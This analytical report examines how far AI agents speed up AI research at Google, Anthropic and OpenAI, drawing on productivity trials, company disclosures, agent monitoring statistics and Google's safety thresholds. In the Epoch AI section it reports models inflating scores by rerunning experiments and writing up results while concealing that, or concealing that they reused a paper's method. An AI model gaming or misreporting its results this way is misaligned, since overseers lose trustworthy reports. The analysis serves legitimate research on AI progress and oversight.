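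Kavukcuoglu's claim means that without self-improvement, Gemini would have been worse or would have arrived later. A proper test would compare Gemini with a second version built by the same people with the same chips but without AI's help. No such model exists, so the best substitute is to look at other possible causes of the gain, the dates, and what is known about how much AI speeds up technical work.

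### What else could have improved Gemini?

The pre-training run is the most obvious candidate explanation for Gemini's gain. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, on 22 July, Pichai (2026) said Google had started its "most ambitious pre-training run yet, for Gemini 4". A larger network trained on more data usually makes better predictions, and every model built on it benefits. The Decoder's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's next leap depends on building* interpreted his remark that Google needed much larger base models as an admission that it could not catch up without them. Pichai gave this explanation two months before the first Gemini 4 model appeared, which makes it more convincing than one offered afterwards.

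Google also had more compute. In July, Alphabet raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, though Pichai said the company still could not meet demand. Kavukcuoglu is also Google's chief AI architect, and according to Morris, that job lets him help settle disputes over who gets TPUs. Giving Gemini a larger share would allow longer training and more experiments, even without new ideas.

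The reorganisation in August came too late to shape the start of the pre-training run, but Google's priorities had begun to change in the spring, when it assembled its special coding team. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that no sudden change had made the laboratory good. According to Morris, he said that Google had identified the necessary investments six or seven months earlier, and that they had gradually succeeded one after another. Google would therefore have identified them in April or May, when Hassabis still ran the laboratory.

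This is Kavukcuoglu's most informative statement about the cause of Gemini's progress, and it suggests that the headline is too simple. It is consistent with his claim about self-improvement. Self-improvement may have been one of the bets, since Brin had presented the coding team's work as a step towards AI that improves itself, but it would then be one investment among several.

Google had also learned from its earlier agents. Antigravity, its tool for building software with agents, had more than 2.4 million weekly users by July. The same harness connects Google's search engine, the Gemini app and its cloud services, according to Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026) reports that Gemini Spark, an agent that runs errands on the web, had just reached more countries. Developers can see where agents get stuck in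 each product and turn those failures into practice tasks for the next model. Such lessons should help most on tasks with many steps, where Argon improved most. A better harness can also raise a coding agent's score without changing the model.

The pace of the releases has a simpler explanation than self-improvement. Morris describes the four Gemini 4 models as tuned to different degrees for speed or for deep research. If they share most of their development, Google may have released one advance in four parts. Google had also decided to release models more often before any of these four was ready. The Next Web's *Google is not losing the AI race, Pichai tells doubters* reports that Pichai promised in July to release models almost monthly. In *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2*, a note from the consultancy Aragon Research, Lundy saw this as a response to the rapid releases of OpenAI and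 Anthropic. Help from AI would make such a schedule easier to keep, but Google could also keep it by dividing its work into smaller releases.

These causes can't be added up, because some of them strengthen others. Suppose that a larger base model alone would have raised Gemini's score by six points, that the agents' changes alone would have raised it by two, and that together they raised it by ten. Removing the agents' changes would lower the score by four points and removing the larger base would lower it by eight, which adds up to twelve points when the whole gain was ten. Kavukcuoglu said something similar about teams that compete for compute: their work accumulates, and each part feeds the others. Even Google might therefore struggle to give self-improvement a single percentage of the gain.

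### What could agents have influenced before Argon?

Google announced Argon on 30 September, ten weeks after Pichai's 22 July remarks about the pre-training run. If Argon came from that run, Google must have chosen the network's size, its structure and most of its training data by 22 July. Changing the size or structure partway through would normally mean starting again.

Agents could have helped with the preparations by tuning settings on small networks, writing training code and filtering data. AlphaEvolve had already cut Gemini's training time by 1%. But the agents available in the spring were weaker than those available in the autumn. Google announced Gemini 3.6 Flash, which did much better than its predecessor on machine-learning tasks, only the day before Pichai spoke. Google's staff presumably had access to it earlier, but perhaps not early enough to affect the main design.

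During the training run, agents could have watched for hardware failures, investigated sudden rises in the error and tested changes to the data for the final weeks. Such work prevents waste and can improve the result somewhat, but it can't make the network larger.

Agents had their best opportunity to improve the model during post-training, when they could try many variations on a finished base model. If Google used agent loops on Argon like those it had described for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the loops may have contributed a good deal to Argon's progress on long tasks.

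The later models allowed more time for the agents' work to have an effect. Carbon came out 14 weeks after Pichai's remarks, and its nine-point lead over Argon is the most promising place to look for the agents' contribution. But that holds only if the two share a base model, and the July run may have produced Carbon rather than Argon.

The agents that Kavukcuoglu described on the podcast don't settle the matter, since they were working on the next Gemini.

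### How much can partial automation speed up the whole?

Suppose that AI did make much of the research faster. The effect on the whole project still depends on the work that AI leaves untouched. Let *f* be the share of the original time that goes into steps AI can speed up, and let *s* be how many times faster those steps become. If the project used to take one unit of time, the untouched steps still take 1 − *f*, and the others now take *f*/*s*. The whole project therefore becomes

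1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times as fast. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Dubach (2026) applies it to programming and estimates that writing code takes up 25–35% of software development. By the formula, a tool that wrote all the code instantly would make development only 1.33 to 1.54 times as fast.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026. If *f* is 0.26 to match, the whole becomes 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times as fast, even with unlimited *s*. If *f* is 0.9 and *s* is 10, the whole becomes about 5.3 times as fast, and the tenth of the work done without AI takes up more than half of the new total time. These speedups are illustrations, not estimates for Google or Anthropic.

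The formula also helps to distinguish "a major factor" from "the main factor", two of the phrases reporters used for Kavukcuoglu's claim. If progress is proportional to the amount of research done, and AI makes research *S* times as fast, then a fraction 1 − 1/*S* of the progress in any period would not have happened without AI. That fraction is 26% for a speed-up of 1.35 and 81% for a speed-up of 5.3. To account for more than half of the progress, AI must more than double the overall speed of research, which it can do only by speeding up steps that used to take more than half the time. Self-improvement could therefore be a major factor at Google with fairly modest automation, but it could be the main factor only if AI had changed most of the research process.

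It is easy to choose the wrong *f*. Suppose a project takes 20 weeks, with five spent on coding, five on planning and analysis, and ten on waiting for experiments to run on the chips. Coding is half of the researchers' labour but a quarter of the project's time. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, using *f* = 0.5 gives an overall speed-up of 1.8. The correct value, *f* = 0.25, gives 1.3, because the researchers still have to wait for the experiments.

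The steps also have to be necessary. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, illustrates this with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing four documents and four hours making four code changes. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the same work takes six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 33%. But if the engineer uses the two saved hours to make four more code changes, the full day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, which looks like a speed-up of 50%. The value of the work increases by somewhere between 33% and 50%, as long as the engineer divides the time sensibly.

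The gap widens as AI improves. In a similar METR example where coding becomes five times as fast, the old tasks go 67% faster and the new ones 200% faster, while the value of the work rises by 124%. METR calls jobs "Cadillac tasks" if people take them on only because AI has made them quick. A laboratory whose agents build hundreds of elegant charts may appear to save thousands of hours without getting a better model any sooner.

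Thomas Kwa, whose analysis of Anthropic's productivity others at METR dispute, argues that faster coding can raise output only to a fixed limit if every piece of code depends on other work that AI can't speed up. A team that spends half its time on that other work can at most double its output.

The formula assumes that the steps happen one after another, so it overstates the benefit if engineers already write code while they wait for experiments. It also assumes that AI does the same work faster rather than finding better ideas. An agent that discovered how to train Gemini with half the compute would shorten the waiting too, and the formula would understate its contribution. Finally, the formula describes a single project, so it doesn't show whether progress could keep accelerating from one generation to the next.

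### What have controlled trials found?

In the best-known trial, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR studied 16 experienced developers between February and June 2025. The developers chose 246 tasks from mature open-source projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. According to the abstract, reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although the developers had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

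That result is now out of date, because the developers mostly used a code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, models that are several generations old. But it still shows that experts can be badly wrong about whether AI is helping them, which is a reason for caution about any laboratory's impression of its own progress, including Kavukcuoglu's.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The results, which METR (2026) published in February, leaned the other way:

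| Trial | Developers | Time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original developers | 10 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero effect. METR also considers the results unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger.

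*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and found a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% for tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who seemed to gain most. So the developers could partly predict where AI would help, though the gains were modest.

Other trials had more favourable results. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026), a review, cites a 55.8% speed-up on one narrowly defined task and an increase of about 26% in completed tasks across three company trials with 4,867 developers. Beginners gained the most. The effect depends on the developer's experience, the novelty of the task and the age of the software, so it is risky to apply any of these figures to Gemini's engineers. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found that researchers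 had used 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes, but a typical study used only five. They concluded that AI assistants can help but that the evidence doesn't support a simple general answer.

As trials became harder to run, METR tried easier methods. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff had done with Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI help, and METR compared this with the time the staff had spent. The staff appeared to finish their tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast, and the person with the highest figure usually ran more than two agents at once. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit because they include tasks that nobody would have done without AI, and leave out meetings and other work the staff did without Claude Code.

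METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from a 1.4-fold to a 2-fold increase. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier mistakes, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

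Epoch AI, a research group, made similar estimates for 41 core contributors to OpenAI's coding tool Codex, but its AI judges assessed finished code changes rather than records of how people had worked with agents. In the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced code that would have taken an unaided engineer more than 24 hours on 8% of their working days, up from 2% a year earlier. These contributors are more like Gemini's engineers than most, but Epoch AI too describes its result as an upper limit on the time saved, and the result covers only programming.

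Google's public examples are weak compared with this evidence. Pichai said in July that a Chrome team was on track to finish a two-year project in three months by having models reorganise existing code. This eightfold speedup was a forecast for a single project that suited AI well, and Google did not have a second team do the same work by hand.

None of the METR trials tested the agents Google was using in the autumn of 2026, which were much more capable. The trials also measured individual programming tasks, not the work of deciding what to test on thousands of chips. They therefore can't refute Kavukcuoglu's claim, but they do show why his impression, or that of Google's engineers, isn't enough to establish it.

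### What could Google publish?

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of training recipes, the full sets of data, settings and code that Google uses to make its models. Google could list every change made since an earlier Gemini's recipe and record whether a person or an agent proposed it. It could then train small models with the old recipe alone, with only the people's changes added, with only the agents' changes added, and with both, using the same compute for each. Google would have to repeat each run several times, since luck affects the scores, and use several sizes of network to see whether the benefits grow or disappear with scale.

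One could express the result as the compute each recipe needs to reach a fixed score. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the 14 measures it proposes for tracking how far AI has automated AI research. Suppose the new recipe needs a quarter of the old one's compute, and the agents' changes account for a factor of 1.1 in that fourfold improvement. The people's changes then account for a factor of about 3.6. Because the factors multiply, we compare their shares using logarithms, which makes the agents' share ln 1.1 / ln 4, or about 7%. If the agents' factor were 2, their share would be half.

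Such a comparison would show how much the agents' changes were worth, but not whether people would have found them anyway. Other software, for example, independently caught AlphaEvolve's chip improvement. To measure what people would have found without agents, Google could randomly assign research questions to teams with and without them, giving both the same chips and deadline. Chan and colleagues recommend such comparisons, including teams made up only of AI systems, but acknowledge that they take considerable effort.

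Google could publish simpler figures in the meantime, such as how it divides compute between agents' experiments and other work, and how its researchers spend their time. If it also said when it fixed the design of each Gemini 4 model and which agents it had at the time, outsiders could rule out some of the possible explanations.

Anthropic has already let an outside group, METR, try to work out how much of its progress is due to AI. For *METR's Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on test scores, compute and staffing. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they found that models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. They tentatively credited AI with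 80% of the acceleration.

AI's share of total progress is smaller than its share of the speedup. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI supplied 0.8 of the extra 1, or 40% of the total. AI would then be a major cause of Anthropic's current progress but not responsible for most of it, although it had already helped somewhat during the earlier period. The estimate is also very uncertain, because the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and METR gets 1.4 when it includes other companies' models.

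Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to keep it from competitors. Google would probably want to do the same, but it could publish the scores from the four training recipes without describing what changed in them.

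## How much of their AI research do Anthropic's and OpenAI's models do?

Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision. OpenAI has published no equivalent share, but it reports that its agents now work about three times as many hours as its researchers. It also says it has met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Neither company claims that its research runs without people. Most of these figures come from the companies' own staff and models, but they are much more informative about who does the work than anything Google has published about Gemini.

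### What does Anthropic's 26% mean?

The figure comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

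The rating scale comes from Epoch AI and runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without people. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise, which is evidently what Anthropic means by "led". For example, a researcher might ask for a better learning-rate schedule and leave an agent to choose the candidates, run the trials and recommend a winner. AL4 therefore matches the agents that run their own experiments rather than a closed loop. Claude did not reach AL5 on any of the work Anthropic measured, but more than 90% of that work was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

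In February the share that Claude led was under 1%. The measure counts only tasks above a cut-off, so the rise by August doesn't mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time. It will finish about 12% of attempts unaided, so an engineer usually has to step in. At 97% per step it will finish 54% of attempts, and a rater could reasonably move the task from "collaboration" to "led", even though the agent was already doing nine steps in ten before the change.

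This also makes it risky to extend the trend. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the writer Benjamin Todd extended it and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. That could happen, but the tasks nearest the cut-off cross it first, and the remaining tasks may be much harder.

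One good decision about the next base model may be worth more than hundreds of repairs to data-processing code, so the share of tasks doesn't measure the share of progress either. Having Claude rate Claude's work is convenient at this scale, but the model doing the rating may overlook the same problems as the model that did the work. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. These evaluators could rate a random sample of the tasks and check how often they agree with Claude.

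"Under human supervision" also needs qualification, because staff can't be reading most of what the agents do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring software examined more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. Other software flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to people. Staff may also check the results of work they have requested.

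Anthropic has also tested something closer to research judgement. It took difficult points in real research sessions and checked whether Claude could choose a better next step than the researcher had. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude's success rate as 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Research consists largely of such decisions, so this is more informative than a count of tasks. But the result depends on which points Anthropic chose, because a set in which the researcher had often gone wrong would make Claude's judgement look better than it is.

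### Why is code a poor measure of research?

Anthropic published further figures in October, in the securities filing for its planned stock-market listing. According to Infobae's report on the filing that month, Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) presents the first figure as the share of Claude's own code that Claude writes. Like Google's 75%, the figure covers much besides the software that trains the models.

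Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The report appeared in the middle of the quarter for which the company later gave the 45-fold figure, so Anthropic did not think its research had sped up by anything like that much.

A standard formula from economics explains some of the difference. In a note for METR (2026), Kwa applied it to Anthropic's earlier report that its engineers were producing eight times as much code. Research output *Y* depends on the quantity of code *C* and the quantity of everything else *N*:

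*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1−*β*),

where *β* is the share of researchers' time that goes into coding. If code grows by a factor *M* and nothing else changes, output grows by *M*^*β*. With half the time spent on coding, eight times the code gives √8, or about 2.8 times the output.

The same calculation turns a 45-fold increase into a 6.7-fold one, or 2.6-fold if coding takes a quarter of the time. Both results are probably too high, because the formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other things, such as good ideas or chips to test them on. It also assumes that the extra code is as useful as the old, although much of it may be for "Cadillac tasks" that nobody would have bothered with before. For this reason, an author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code.

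Asking staff has not settled the question. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. By April, Anthropic was reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, but it also estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and guesses that speeding up researchers' labour fivefold would be enough. Even people who accepted the fourfold figure could therefore disagree about whether AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress or hardly changed it.

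Anthropic, like Google, had financial reasons to emphasise automation in its filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads "closing the loop" as the company's core business plan, and notes the company's warning that it will lose to rivals if this plan fails. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in such filings, so the numbers are probably accurate, but the law doesn't require those numbers to measure research progress.

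### Has OpenAI built an automated researcher?

In a livestream in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*). On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first goal by its own measurements. It also said it was making strong progress towards the second, now due by March 2028.

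OpenAI defines a "research intern" as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticizes the company for setting the goal, defining it, measuring the results and judging them itself. That criticism is fair, but the claim is plausible because the definition is modest and still leaves someone else to define the task. Even the 2028 researcher, as OpenAI now describes it, would work under human supervision, so meeting that goal would not by itself create a closed loop.

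By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, the best-known figure in the post. A workday is eight hours, so this comes to 24.8 hours of agent time per human workday, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher. Before June, the agents' total running time was less than the staff's working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly points out that the figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Running time is also a poor guide to output, since an agent that takes a day to do an hour's work adds 24 hours to the total.

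Costs also rose, with the median researcher using more than $600 of model output a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Experiments per researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI says it can't credit the whole increase to agents because it also had far more compute.

OpenAI also examined what the agents were doing, using a task list from Epoch AI modelled on those economists use to track automation in ordinary jobs. The list divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. OpenAI sorted the text its agents wrote into these phases and found that every kind of work had grown since January, with notable increases in monitoring runs and giving technical help. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total.

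That last result probably understates the agents' influence a little, because a plan takes far less text than a program. An agent could recommend in one sentence that the laboratory use a week of compute on a new schedule, then write thousands of lines of code to test it. But OpenAI also says that people still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

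The agents have reduced how much OpenAI's researchers need colleagues' help with broken experiments. Several teams have held office hours for this, and attendance has fallen so far that one team stopped holding them. Researchers also ask fewer questions in a main support channel, and OpenAI knows of no other human-staffed channel where they now ask them instead. I give this more weight than the figures for hours or spending, because researchers would have kept asking colleagues if the agents' help weren't good enough.

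The agents still need help with longer work. OpenAI used another AI system to judge whether they had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and the success rate generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had intervened at least once. Agents that need this much help could fit the description of an intern working "under human direction", but they are a long way from being able to develop the next GPT model alone.

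### What have outsiders found?

METR's assessment of Anthropic found that progress was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025. It is the only assessment in which outsiders saw much of a laboratory's internal evidence. METR saw the scores of unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees, but it did not have free access to the company's systems. Lorica adds that other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

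Adding recent unreleased models raised one estimate of the acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise steady progress. Outsiders can judge whether Gemini is improving faster only from its released models, so they could miss a real acceleration or mistake one good release for a trend.

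METR's estimate was higher than many people had expected. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while Anthropic's estimate in late September was at least 1.5. But Anthropic's redactions make the case hard to check, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

By Amdahl's law, speeding up only the 26% of the work that Claude leads could not double the company's pace. But Claude also helps with most of the other tasks, and faster collaboration on those could account for the rest of the increase. The 26% is therefore a poor estimate of how much Claude contributes, and may well be too low.

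Epoch AI instead tested whether models could do a whole research project alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each and told them to invent a better post-training method. For comparison, they used a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen. Its method lets a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

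Neither model came close to matching the paper's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower and seemed to copy existing techniques. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for training time and excluding gains that broke the spirit of the task. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and both wrote in their reasoning that this would inflate the results. GPT-5.6 Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, while Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing.

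Newer models did not solve the task either, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the paper's method without disclosing this. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and stopped using it after several bad results. This suggests the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

The test doesn't contradict METR. It covers one project, and laboratories have stronger models, more compute and researchers who can help an agent that gets stuck. AI that can't yet invent a training method can still speed up research a great deal by writing code and fixing experiments. But the misleading write-ups are directly relevant to Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures, since both companies rely on AI systems to judge how well AI systems work. They are also relevant to Google's agents, which reportedly evaluate some of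 their own experiments.

Epoch AI has since tried the newest models on its own staff's work, and its *Our latest work* reports that neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard it expects of an employee. METR is finding such abilities harder to measure as they improve (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In the spring, Claude Mythos Preview could already work on tasks of at least 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could test without writing new tasks.

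### Where does Google's disclosure stand?

The three companies measure such different things that nobody can rank them by automation.

| Company | What it measures | Latest figures | Who does the rating | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Level of automation of each research task; code | 26% of work led by Claude; over 90% of code contributions | Claude; METR separately estimated the pace of progress | An outside check of Claude's ratings; the redacted evidence |
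| OpenAI | Agents' hours, types of work and success rates | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI staff and an AI classifier | An overall share of research; the effect on progress |
| Google | Code; savings from individual projects | 75% of new code; 1% off Gemini's training time | Google | The agents' share of research and compute; their effect on Gemini 4 |

Google's two figures are also the oldest. The code share dates from April 2026 and the saving in training time from May 2025, before any of the agents Kavukcuoglu was talking about. Anthropic and OpenAI have published measurements from the summer of 2026 and explained how they made them.

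Google may be at a similar stage to OpenAI, since Kavukcuoglu's description of agents that plan, run and evaluate experiments would fit OpenAI's research intern quite well. But he made a stronger claim about results than OpenAI did, with less evidence. OpenAI warned that the overall pace of research would probably not rise as fast as its figures for agents, whereas Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with gains in a released product.

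OpenAI and Anthropic have also recently begun to publish their pre-training loss, which measures how badly a base model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the company's figures for models going back to GPT-3.5 in November, and Anthropic replied with its own curve on 4 December. Pachocki proposed that laboratories agree on loss limits, and that each laboratory cross a limit only after its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss.

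A loss curve for Gemini would help separate improvements in the base model from those made afterwards, though it couldn't show whether people or agents were responsible. If the loss fell sharply between Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, the larger pre-training run would be a likely source of much of the gain. If the loss barely moved, most of the gain must have come from post-training or the harness, where agents had more chance to contribute.

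## What do Google's own safety tests say about Gemini's ability to do AI research?

In its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, Google said that AI systems were automating some parts of AI research, but that the research as a whole had not sped up significantly. The next month, Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with Gemini's recent gains. Both statements can be true if self-improvement was one of several useful contributors, but they are very hard to reconcile if it was the main cause.

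### Why AI research counts as a risk

Google tests its most capable models under its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the abilities Google considers dangerous and what the company will do when a model has them. Most of these abilities would help people do things Google wants to prevent, such as making biological weapons. AI research is an odd entry because it is Google's own business, and the company wants its models to be good at it.

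Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes AI research ability in its list because, if poorly managed, this ability could "reduce society's overall ability to manage AI risks". A laboratory whose models improve much faster than before has less time to test each one. Someone who stole a model with this ability could use it to build stronger ones, including models with the other abilities on the list. A model that worked against its developers' intentions could do more damage if it was also doing the research on its successors.

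In its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google described a future in which AI progresses too fast for human oversight and governance to respond. It said this and similar dangers could come from two abilities, accelerating AI research and automating it. Google thought the two would probably appear together, but set a separate level for each because either could increase some of the risks on its own.

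The separation makes sense because a laboratory could hand a whole team's work to agents without progressing any faster, if the team had spent most of its time waiting for chips. It could also double its pace while people still made every important decision. IFP, a US think tank, drew a similar distinction when it examined a letter in which employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research. It found empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but thought people understood much less about how much automation would speed up AI progress.

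### Acceleration and automation

Google calls its main thresholds critical capability levels, which are the levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. The current definitions come from version 3.1 of the framework, which Google published on 17 April 2026. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported in late September that this was still the newest version.

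A model reaches the acceleration level if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and the result is "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates". A model that nobody had yet used for research would therefore not qualify, however capable it was. The definition gives no number for "substantially" and no dates for "historical", so careful assessors could disagree about whether a pace 30% faster than before is enough or whether it must double.

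The automation level concerns only ability. A model reaches it if it "can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is "focused on improving AI capabilities", at roughly the same total cost. The cost condition excludes agents that could replace a team only with far more compute than the team's budget would buy.

"Any team" could mean at least one team or every team. Under the first reading, a model could qualify by replacing a small group that tunes learning-rate schedules. Under the second, it would have to be able to replace all of Google's capability researchers, which comes close to a closed loop. The second reading fits better with the precautions Google recommends.

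Those precautions mostly concern theft. Google recommends security level 3 for a model at the acceleration level and level 4 for one at the automation level, on a scale based on work by the research organisation RAND. For models that cross its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation, it recommends only level "2+". Level 3 may add measures that prevent anyone from accessing the model's weights on their own, and level 4 may add isolation of the weights and stronger data-centre security. Google reasons that a thief with a model at the automation level and enough computers could soon reach abilities far beyond the others on its list.

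It recommends less security for acceleration, partly on the grounds that the speed-up will probably come from "systems of models integrated with workflows", which would make stolen weights less useful on their own. The agents Kavukcuoglu talked about on the podcast fit that description, since they need Google's chips, training code and data as well as a good model.

### From an early warning to a response

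Google fully assesses each new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It tries to give the model suitable tools and enough compute for the tests to show what a well-built agent using the model could do. It also sets an alert threshold somewhat below each critical level, to catch models that might reach that level before the next assessment.

How far the alert threshold must be below the critical level depends on how fast the models are improving. Suppose the critical level corresponds to success on 80% of a set of research projects, and scores rise by ten points between assessments. An alert threshold of 75% would be too high, because a model that scored 74% would not trigger an alert and the next one could score 84%. The threshold would have to be 70% or lower. If AI then doubled the pace of improvement, the threshold would have to be 60% or lower. In this domain,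 the ability Google is testing for can shorten the warning. The framework allows Google to test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer too small.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google works out how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response plan, with help from outside experts if necessary. The plan will usually include safeguards, but if Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it can move the alert threshold instead. Moving the threshold is sensible when a test has turned out to be too easy, but having that option means that an alert by itself commits Google to little more than analysis and a plan.

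A model that reaches either of the two critical levels needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for its intended use. Google would also develop safeguards such as monitoring, auditing and limits on what the model can access. An internal governance body must accept the remaining risk before the company releases the model or uses it internally for high-risk purposes.

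Google does not require these safeguards before developing a model further. It must still consider the model's security adequate, but that security can fall short of the recommended level, for example if it matches what other companies give similar models. Crossing the acceleration level would therefore not oblige Google to stop training Gemini or to take agents off research it considers low-risk. If a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, Google aims to share relevant information with governments.

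### How can anyone test a model's research ability?

Google can assess Gemini's ability to do AI research from its own records as well as from tests. Tests for help with biological weapons have to be conservative, because outsiders may work much harder than Google does to get dangerous help out of a model. But Google does not expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it would probably be among the first to notice if Gemini could greatly accelerate that research. Its safety assessors can therefore use the same kind of internal evidence as Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory.

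Tests are still useful because records show only what people have already asked a model to do. The AI Agent Index, an MIT-hosted database, lists RE-Bench as Google's test of autonomy for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google judged the model to be below its threshold. RE-Bench, which METR created in 2024, consists of seven open-ended research engineering tasks. METR had human experts attempt them for eight hours at a time to compare their results with those of AI agents.

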